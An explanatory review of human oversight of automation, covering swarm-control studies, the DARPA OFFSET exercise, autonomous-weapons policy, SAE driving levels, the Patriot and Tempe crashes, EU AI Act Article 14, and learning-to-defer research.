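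The mixed condition was a form of adaptive automation triggered only by the recent rate of finding targets. In a 2022 review, *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming*, Aya Hussein and colleagues argued for a more flexible system that would take account of the mission's objectives and complexity, the interaction between the person and the swarm, the current level of automation and the operator's state. Their framework lists what such a system could measure but does not test whether changing a swarm's autonomy on this basis improves results.

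### Shepherding commands

All these experiments depend on the robots accepting commands. Birds near a runway cannot be commanded, but a person may be able to move them with a robot that they avoid, as a shepherd moves sheep with a dog. Yadav and colleagues tested two ways of controlling such a robot. In virtual reality, 24 people had 90 seconds to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen. The animals followed the flocking rules, plus a term that pushed them away from the robot when it came near.

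In one condition, people steered the helper directly with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons for four commands based on those that shepherds give to dogs: circle left, circle right, drive and stop. The helper worked out the movements itself. For the drive command, it kept moving to a point behind the flock,

$$\mathbf{P} = \mathbf{C} - (R+d)\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}$$

where $\mathbf{C}$ is the centre of the flock, $R$ its radius, $d$ a safety margin and $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ the direction from the flock to the pen. If the flock is 40 metres from the pen and has a radius of 6 metres, and the margin is 2 metres, the helper stands 48 metres from the pen, directly behind the flock.

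People penned about 20 animals with the commands and 10 with the joystick. They rated their workload on the 21-point NASA-TLX scale at 9.66 with the commands and 11.87 with the joystick. Both differences were highly significant. Yadav and colleagues had expected the commands to help most with a loose flock that tends to scatter, but found no significant evidence of this.

The drive command solves much of the task, because the helper already has the pen's location and the position it should take. The experiment had no condition in which the helper drove the flock by itself, so it does not show how much the person's choice of commands added. Ten of the 24 participants preferred the joystick even though people generally scored worse with it, and 14 suggested some combination of joystick and commands. One wanted a button to adjust how tightly the helper circled, and another wanted several helpers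 to collect animals that had split off. These requests resemble the case for delegation by plays.

### The OFFSET exercise of November 2021

The largest study of swarm control outside the laboratory comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its final exercise took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base in the southern United States. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the commanders of one of the two teams. That team used small ground robots and drones costing roughly $750 to $3,900 each. The vehicles had to search buildings for information, then find and secure a target. Printed codes represented clues, civilians, enemies and explosives, and some had radio beacons that could disable a vehicle.

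The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with the vehicles and discoveries marked on it. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan of "tactics", such as inspecting the outside of a building. The commander started each phase of the plan with a signal and then issued further tactics as information came in. To inspect another building, the commander could point at it with a hand controller and choose the tactic from a menu. A central program called the dispatcher then picked nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and the vehicles planned their own routes. The commander could also select vehicles one by one, which gave more control but took longer.

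This was only partly a swarm by Kolling and colleagues' definition, because a central program assigned the vehicles and they followed explicit plans. But it still gave the commander the advantage expected of a swarm, since one order could send out dozens of vehicles. On 16 November, when DARPA had invited visitors to watch, one commander used 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated ones, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The "100" in the study's title therefore includes simulated vehicles and does not mean that 100 real ones were active at once.

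#### How the researchers estimated workload

Adams and colleagues estimated five kinds of workload: cognitive, auditory, speech, physical and visual. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Every five seconds, neural networks trained in earlier laboratory work estimated workload from the latest readings. The researchers combined the estimates into one score from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload.

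The two commanders took turns, and the researchers obtained 12,181 usable estimates from twelve shifts. Of these, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range. Adams and colleagues give the figure as 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the 11,804 normal estimates rather than the total.

Their abstract also states that the commanders "frequently" crossed the overload threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about how often the peaks came and the other is about how long they lasted. At five seconds each, the 377 overload estimates add up to about 31 minutes out of nearly 17 hours, but they occurred in eight of the twelve shifts and clustered at difficult times. On 16 November, 16.2% of the estimates were in the overload range while the visitors watched, compared with 4.7% during the rest of that shift.

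#### What overloaded the commanders

The number of vehicles does not explain the peaks in workload well. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November, when the network kept failing and the commander was trying to get tactics to work with 30 simulated vehicles. Less than half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out tactics, but workload stayed mostly in the normal range.

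Some workload peaks occurred when commanders had to handle vehicles individually, so their effort again grew with the number of robots. The dispatcher did not distinguish between real and simulated drones, so one commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people near the launch area. That commander described feeling "red lined" whenever the automatic selection could not be trusted. Placing a ground robot within a couple of feet of an object was also slow.

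Impatience probably contributed as well. When many vehicles launched together, they blocked each other's paths, and commanders normally waited for the blockages to clear on their own. With visitors watching, the commander issued tactics early to clear them, and estimated workload reached overload within the first five minutes. It is unclear from the study whether waiting would have cleared the launch area sooner, but it would have been less work.

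#### How far the figures can be trusted

Visual workload is the biggest gap in the estimates. No eye tracker fitted the headset, so Adams and colleagues used a constant taken from a model of someone supervising a single drone. Watching the display was a large part of the job, but the visual score could not rise when there was too much to see, so the 3% may be too low. Stress inflated the estimates because it raises heart rate and breathing, which the algorithm partly counted as physical effort. At one point on 16 November, it estimated a physical workload of 63 for a commander whose actual exertion was much lower, which helped push the total just over 60. The noise meter failed for most of the exercise, so the researchers filled in the missing values with random draws based on the good readings.

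The two commanders had worked on the project since 2017, helped develop the system, and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Their experience shows that trained people can direct this many vehicles for shifts of up to three and a half hours, but not how many soldiers or firefighters could learn to do so, how long training would take, or how an average operator's workload would compare. Adams and colleagues also did not report a mission score to compare with the workload estimates, so there is no way to tell whether the commanders did worse when overloaded.

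Neither commander worked alone. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety, ran the dispatcher and sometimes told the commander which building to inspect next. On the last day both commanders shared control of 140 real vehicles and some simulated ones, with the town divided between them. One said this lowered the workload, while the other found it higher because they had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused what. A fair count of staff per vehicle would include the whole team, as it would for a robotaxi company.

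### When a swarm changes size

During the OFFSET shifts, dozens of vehicles could drop out within minutes and return later. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. Its two online studies had 16 and 18 participants, who watched seven-second clips of a simulated flock of coloured drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

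The first study used clips of 4 to 20 drones, and the number either stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. People tended to report a higher workload for a given number of drones right after watching a slightly larger flock, and an equal or lower workload right after watching a slightly smaller one. Hunt and colleagues call the first effect workload residue. Accuracy hardly changed.

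The second study used 8 to 24 drones and changed their number by up to 16. The effect on workload still appeared with changes of four but disappeared with changes of eight or more. This time, accuracy fell after an increase and rose after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change shocks people into a mental reset, and they count this as support for their third hypothesis. But the hypothesis as they had stated it predicted that workload would differ more from the baseline after larger changes, and it differed less.

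The studies were small, and Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests for these patterns. People who rate clip after clip may also give ratings close to their previous one, which could produce the effect of small changes without any lasting mental strain. Hunt and colleagues advise adding robots gradually and removing them in larger groups. The participants were not controlling a swarm, so this is a reasonable idea to test on people who are. Software could detect a missing drone more easily than a person can.

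### Language models as an interface

A large language model can turn an ordinary sentence into a command for a swarm. In *FlockGPT* (2024), Artem Lykov and colleagues used a model to convert a user's description of a shape into a mathematical surface, and simulated drones then arranged themselves around it. Beginners could build complex figures after a few rounds of corrections. However, the researchers did not compare the system with another interface, and forming a shape is much simpler than a task such as searching a town.

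In *LLM2Swarm* (2024), Volker Strobel, Marco Dorigo and Mario Fritz described two ways to connect a language model to a robot swarm. In the first, the model writes and checks the robots' control program, which the robots then run without the model. In the second, each robot runs its own model and uses it to interpret what it senses and to communicate with people and other robots. They demonstrated both but did not measure operators' workload. *GenSwarm* (2025), by Wenkang Ji and colleagues, took the first method further with a system that writes control code from a plain-language instruction and installs it on real robots.

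In terms of the four ways to steer, a language model mostly makes it easier for the operator to choose a behaviour or set parameters, or lets the operator create a behaviour that nobody had prepared. The operator's effort stays constant as the swarm grows, but a single short order can also send every robot to the wrong place. Showing the interpreted order on a map before the robots move would let the operator catch some of these mistakes. Language is less suited to the tasks that the OFFSET commanders found most tedious, such as placing a robot within two feet of an object, where pointing is quicker than talking.

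### Swarms in combat

Publicly reported combat swarms have been much smaller than those in OFFSET. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in more than a hundred operations, usually with three drones and at most eight. People chose the target and authorised the attack, and the drones coordinated with one another to set when each would strike.

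On the ten-level scale, the decision to attack was at level 5 and the timing at level 7 or higher. Policies on autonomous weapons mainly concern the decision to attack. With three drones and one target, a person has a realistic chance to consider that decision. If a hundred drones each found its own target, authorising the attacks one at a time would again be $O(n)$ work, and approving them all together would mean that nobody had looked at most of them.

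## Levels and human oversight in standards and law, 2003 to 2026

Military policy, engineering standards and laws now set some of the points at which a person steps in when automated systems control weapons, drive cars or make decisions about people, so designers cannot always choose them. A rule can require a human in the loop, but whether that person can do anything useful depends on what they can see and how long they have. The outcome of two shootdowns in 2003 depended on both.

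### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks targets by radar and fires missiles at them. Ballistic missiles leave very little time to respond, so its engineers automated most of the work. In semi-automatic mode an operator approves each engagement, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it, which is level 6.

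On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the aircraft's flight path fitted the very broad criteria for such missiles. The operators saw the missile symbol coming straight towards them on their screen. They checked for the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

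A person was therefore in the loop and approved the shot. But the operators could see only the computer's label for the aircraft, and their one independent check supported the same wrong conclusion. Unlike the students who followed bad advice in Skitka's flight simulator, they had no accurate instruments to consult. Delay might have saved the Tornado, since the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified it as its course changed, but the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

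On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The system was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby and could not fire. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system launched by itself. This was the kind of mode confusion that worries researchers on adaptive automation. An officer who believes the system is at level 5 does not know that it will treat silence as consent, as it does at level 6.

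The Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot system's performance in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the radars had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even an error that occurred once in a million observations would be likely to happen several times. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. More control would help only if operators also had better information, because the Tornado's crew died after a human decision to fire.

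### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons dates from 2012. Its current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (revised January 2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | Nearest level for that choice | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | 5 or lower | Not required |
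| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | 6 | Required, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | 7 or higher | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as any tank of a given model. Under this definition, the Ukrainian drones that timed their own strikes on a target people had chosen would be semi-autonomous, and a US version would not need senior approval.

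The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define the phrase. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that human judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

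Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a valley for two hours and attack any air-defence radar it detects, with no radio contact after launch. Nobody can approve or stop individual strikes. The drone could still comply if the commander had good reason to expect only military radars in the valley during those two hours, and if tests had shown that the drone recognises them and stays inside the area. All the human judgement comes before launch, so it depends on the accuracy of the commander's forecast. If a civilian radar arrives in the second hour, the commander cannot respond.

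The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or request more input. Its interface must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will, a requirement directly relevant to the F/A-18 case. For weapons that need senior approval, three top officials review the design before formal development, and three review the finished system before the military puts it into use. At the second review, they must verify that the interface, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

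A Patriot defending a base would probably not need these reviews. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied places against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people. Crewed aircraft count as equipment. The exemption makes military sense because a base under missile attack cannot wait for individual approvals, but it covers the kind of system whose failures had shown how little a supervising operator may be able to do. Exempt systems must still meet the rules on testing and interfaces.

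Critics have concentrated on the undefined phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text, while CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the wording was central to the US position at the United Nations and that changing it would have been very significant. People inside the department have also misread the policy. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an army colonel developing defences against drones thought, when the policy was nearly ten years old, that it forbade autonomy that it exempts from senior review. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

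Outsiders can hardly judge how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson said that by March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, no weapon had been required to go through one (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The department has disclosed little about reviews since then.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year afterwards (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). It is unclear from public sources whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so new wording may already have replaced the 2023 text. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum, worried that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement.

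Congress may put more specific duties into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and fall back on manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The weapon would also have to record how it selected targets. A strict reading of the duty to allow intervention would rule out the drone in the valley, which the 2023 directive might permit. The draft also urges the department to make the most of these technologies.

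Oversight rules also need staff to carry them out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a military AI project, including some for identifying targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The auditors were checking a separate set of voluntary guidelines, and some projects were at an early stage, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke the directive, which also requires monitoring. The office that promotes the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for autonomous warfare to begin operating by October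 2027.

### The SAE levels of driving automation

Car makers and regulators use six levels that the engineering society SAE International first published in its standard J3016 in 2014. The levels describe who is responsible for each part of the driving rather than how a person and a computer share one decision.

| SAE level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or helps for a moment at most | Drive |
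| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and watch |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and correct the car at any time |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself | Nothing while it is engaged |
| 5 | The same, wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

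The largest change in responsibility is between levels 2 and 3, although the car may steer and brake in much the same way at both. At level 2 the driver has to notice a stopped lorry that the car has failed to detect. At level 3 the car has to detect it, and the driver may look away but must remain able to take over. A driver who reads email is therefore using a level 3 system as intended, but is neglecting the job at level 2.

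At Level 2, drivers must watch a machine that rarely fails, a task Bainbridge thought people did badly, and they have no guarantee of a warning when it does fail. Level 3 systems give a warning, but the person who receives it may not know what is happening on the road, which raises the question of how many seconds that person needs to take over.

Researchers have measured takeover times in many driving simulators. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of takeovers. People took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, but study averages ranged from under one second to almost 20. They responded faster when the situation was urgent, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet or doing another visual task.

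Drivers who respond quickly to a takeover request do not necessarily respond well. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but checked their mirrors less and braked more. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after taking over. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers take over at their own pace, with no emergency, the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

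A limit set at the 2.7-second average would therefore be too short for a large share of drivers, including most of those absorbed in something else. Under the UN regulation for automated lane-keeping, in force since 2021, if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins a manoeuvre to stop safely. At 60 kilometres per hour, the original speed limit for these systems, a car covers about 167 metres in that time. Most people can take the wheel within ten seconds but, on Merat's figures, need longer to drive as steadily as before. The regulation also requires the car to handle sudden dangers itself, because no driver could take over in time.

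### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the car to eventually drive itself without supervision, but at the time an employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene, which in practice was the job of a level 2 driver.

The National Transportation Safety Board published its reconstruction in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

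The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 23 metres away and travelling at roughly 43 miles per hour. It would have needed about 27 metres to stop under full braking, but braking hard would still have reduced the force of the impact. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second in such emergencies, to avoid braking violently for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act during that second. The system did not alert the operator until that second was over, 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking because the two systems might have interfered with each other.

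The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer just before it. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one. It filmed the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings.

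Both parts of that finding are sound, because the operator broke a clear rule and Uber had built a system whose last safeguard was a person doing a task at which people predictably fail. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company in 2019. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Laws on automated decisions about people similarly rely on a person to watch the system. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists "high-risk" uses of AI, including ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and identifying people from camera footage. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

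The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires that they be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically.

These requirements do not specify a level of automation. A bank could comply by having an employee approve each loan refusal (level 5). It could perhaps also comply if its system refused applicants immediately and then notified an employee who could reverse the decision (level 7), although the EU's data protection law separately restricts important decisions made solely by a machine.

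The clause on automation bias is unusual because lawmakers rarely write a finding from experimental psychology into a statute. But awareness of the bias may do little by itself. In the complacency experiments of the 1990s, people using automation of constant reliability missed many faults even though the researchers had warned them that it was imperfect. A provider that adds an on-screen warning would satisfy a narrow reading of the clause but would not much change what the overseer does. Showing the employee an applicant's file before the computer's ranking would be a better way to satisfy the clause, because the employee would form a view first.

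Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate, even though a false match in these fields can do great harm.

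The value of a second check depends on its independence. If each checker accepts one false match in five, two independent checkers will both accept

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$$

or one in 25. If the second checker simply follows the first, the figure stays at one in five. Two checkers who look at the same blurred image, beside the same confidence score, will tend to make the same mistakes. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested pairs directly in 2000, again with students in a flight simulator, and found that two-person crews made about as many automation-bias errors as people working alone. The Act does require the two people to verify a match separately, which is better than having them confer, but a police force could still weaken the check by showing the second officer the first one's answer.

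These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment, part of the digital omnibus package, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, credit and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. There is therefore no record yet of how regulators or courts interpret "effectively".

### Utah's prescribing pilot

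A regulator can also change the level as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and supervision loosens in steps.

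| Patients | What the physician does | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it is issued | 5 |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | 7 |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | 8 for most patients |

Correcting mistakes afterwards, as in the second step, is tolerable for a skin cream but would not be for a drug that can kill with one dose. In the last step, most prescriptions never reach a physician. Level 8 is only an approximate match, because the physician asks about a sample of cases rather than whichever cases seem doubtful.

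How much can 100 approvals establish? If the physician finds no serious errors among $n$ patients, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is about 3% for 100 patients and 0.6% for 500. A system that made a serious mistake with one patient in 50 would have a 13% chance of getting through the first 100 without one. These figures also assume that the physician catches every error. One who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may look less carefully at the next, and a reaction that appears after six weeks will not be visible at the time of approval.

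The weekly sample is even less likely to catch rare errors. If the physician checks 20 cases a week and 1% of prescriptions are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in a given week is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. The problem would then go unnoticed for five or six weeks on average. The narrow list of mild treatments therefore protects patients at least as much as the physician does. Even so, unlike Article 14 and Directive 3000.09, the pilot makes its levels explicit and ties each to a definite amount of experience.

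### Blame and false assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. The 41 policies he examined restricted decisions made solely by machine, preserved officials' discretion, or required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, but Green concluded from the evidence that people mostly cannot. He found that they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and sometimes introduce biases of their own.

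He also claims that the duty then legitimises the system. An agency that wants to use an unreliable crime-prediction algorithm can answer objections by pointing out that an officer makes the final decision. The officer's presence reassures the public and lets the vendor and the agency avoid responsibility, even if the officer approves nearly everything.

When something goes wrong, the overseer may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, despite having had only limited control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. The outcome of the Tempe criminal cases fits this pattern, but the operator had real control and was watching a programme, and the safety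 board criticised the company at length. The Tornado's destruction is a clearer example of limited control, but the British inquiry spread responsibility across the classification criteria, the training, the aircraft's equipment and airspace management. Whether an operator becomes a crumple zone depends partly on how investigators and prosecutors choose to work, and a good inquiry can prevent it.

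Green would still give people a role, but he would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before the public reviews and approves the plan. Defenders of oversight duties can accept much of this, because a duty can itself demand evidence. The word "effectively" in Article 14 could come to require providers to show how many errors overseers catch. Airports already use software that inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and records how many the screeners find. A bank could similarly plant wrong recommendations among loan applications. If its staff caught only 12 out of 40, the bank would know that their approval was a weak safeguard.

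Directive 3000.09 already requires such a demonstration for the weapons it sends to senior review. Because the department publishes little about those reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether the demonstrations are rigorous or whether officials accept a training plan and a working stop button as sufficient. Green's insistence on public review addresses that weakness, though a military will resist such review for weapons, and a hospital or bank could not easily justify the same resistance.

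## Deciding which cases a person should review, since 2018

A system with a single level of automation handles every case the same way. At level 5, a person approves the obvious cases as well as the doubtful ones, and at level 7, nobody reviews either kind before the system acts. Utah's prescribing pilot changes the level as experience accumulates, but at each step the same level covers nearly all patients. Since about 2018, machine learning researchers have worked on deferral, in which a model decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. The designer has to choose a rule for sorting the cases.

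### The reject option

The oldest such rule is the reject option, which the engineer C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 and 1970 for machines that read printed characters. The model attaches a confidence $q$ to each answer, its estimated chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs $C_E$ and passing a case to a person costs $C_R$, the model should pass the case on whenever

$$q < 1 - \frac{C_R}{C_E}$$

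If an error costs $100 and a referral costs $5, the system should refer any case in which its confidence is below 95%. Sheridan and Parasuraman compared expected costs in the same way, but for a whole job rather than one case at a time.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Engineers can correct a model that is generally overconfident by comparing its past confidence with its past results. Overconfidence about an unfamiliar kind of case is harder to correct because the records contain few examples.

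The reject option also does not account for who receives the case. It assigns the same penalty to every referral, whether or not the person can do better than the model. A model that is 55% confident about a blurred photograph of a mole will refer it, even if a dermatologist could only guess from the same image.

### Learning to defer

In their 2018 paper *Predict Responsibly*, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed training a model to take account of the person's abilities. In this approach, called learning to defer, the model passes a case $x$ to the person if the person's estimated chance of being right, $h(x)$, is higher than the model's, $m(x)$. Estimating $h(x)$ requires records of people's past decisions on similar cases, along with the correct answers.

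A designer can train the model first and estimate the person's accuracy separately. Another way is to train the model and the deferral rule together, so as to minimise the mistakes of the whole system:

$$L = \sum_i \left[(1-d_i)\,e^{M}_i + d_i\,e^{H}_i\right]$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if the model passes on case $i$ and 0 if it keeps it, and $e^M_i$ and $e^H_i$ are 1 if the model or the person gets that case wrong. Under joint training, a small model can become more accurate on the cases it keeps by giving up accuracy on those it passes on. Deferring is a yes-or-no choice, which standard training methods cannot adjust gradually. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag addressed this by treating "defer" as one more answer the model can give, and found a smooth substitute for $L$ that leads to the right rule if there is enough data. But a jointly trained model may do very badly on the cases it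 has learned to pass on, so it is a poor fallback when nobody is available to take them.

If people have time to review only some cases, the model should rank cases by the gain from a person's review, $h(x)-m(x)$, and refer them from the top until the time runs out. Suppose the model has a 55% chance of being right on one case and the person 57%, while on another the model has 80% and the person 99%. The reject option would refer the first case, because the model is less sure of it. Referring the second is much better, because the gain is 19 points instead of 2. If some cases take much longer than others, the ranking should use the gain per minute.

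### A worked example

A model and a person each face the same 1,000 cases, 800 easy and 200 hard. The model gets 98% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right. The person gets 93% and 85%.

| Arrangement | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | Total right | Cases the person reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 784 | 140 | 924 | 0 |
| Person alone | 744 | 170 | 914 | 1,000 |
| Model refers the 200 hard cases | 784 | 170 | 954 | 200 |
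| Model refers 200 cases at random | 776 | 146 | 922 | 200 |

Referring the hard cases to a person gives better results than either the model or the person working alone, and the person reads only a fifth as many cases. Referring the same number at random does slightly worse than using the model alone, because most of the referred cases are easy ones, which the model handles better than the person. The benefit therefore depends on how well the model can identify the hard cases. If only half of the 200 referred cases are hard, the total drops to 934. If the person has time for only 100 of the hard cases, the total is 939.

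Referring only a fifth of cases to a person may also save less work than it seems to. If those are the hard cases, and each takes three times as long as an easy one, reviewing them still takes 43% of the time needed to review every case.

The person's 85% accuracy is the least reliable number in the example, because it comes from someone reading easy and hard cases together at an ordinary pace. After deferral, the same person reads only hard cases all day, perhaps with a queue building up. If the pressure cuts their accuracy on those cases to 70%, the total falls to 924, the same as for the model alone, and the employer is paying for 200 readings that don't improve the result. The designer can find this out only by measuring people's accuracy under the new arrangement, not from old records.

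### When a reviewer makes a good model worse

In most workplaces that use AI advice, the model gives an answer for every case instead of deferring on some, and a person makes the final decision. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published the standard summary of how well this worked with earlier systems. They pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and compared each combination of people and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations generally beat people working alone, so a hospital that compared only its doctors with and without the software would have seen an improvement. Very few of the experiments divided the cases or subtasks between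 people and AI in advance, so the result is evidence against having a person review everything, not against deferral.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials of AI in diagnosis. In one trial, physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference, while the model alone scored 92%. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the company's newer system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. The study did not have physicians review the system's answers.

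Simple arithmetic shows why a better model is harder to improve on. Suppose that the model is right in a share $m$ of cases, and that the reviewer corrects a share $r$ of its errors but also spoils a share $w$ of its right answers. Review changes the accuracy by

$$r(1-m) - w\,m$$

Human review can lower accuracy when the model is already highly accurate. A reviewer who corrects 60% of a model's errors but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones would raise accuracy from 80% to 88%, but would lower it from 95% to about 93%, because the more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The break-even model accuracy is $m = r/(r+w)$, where $r$ is the share of errors corrected and $w$ is the share of right answers spoiled. In this example, it is about 92%. A company that upgrades its model but leaves the review step unchanged may not notice that review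 has started to lower accuracy.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that reviewers overrule good advice from AI because they feel a need to contribute, underestimate how good the system is, and trust human judgement more than a machine's. It proposes that systems show their confidence in simple categories and request human help only when it is needed.

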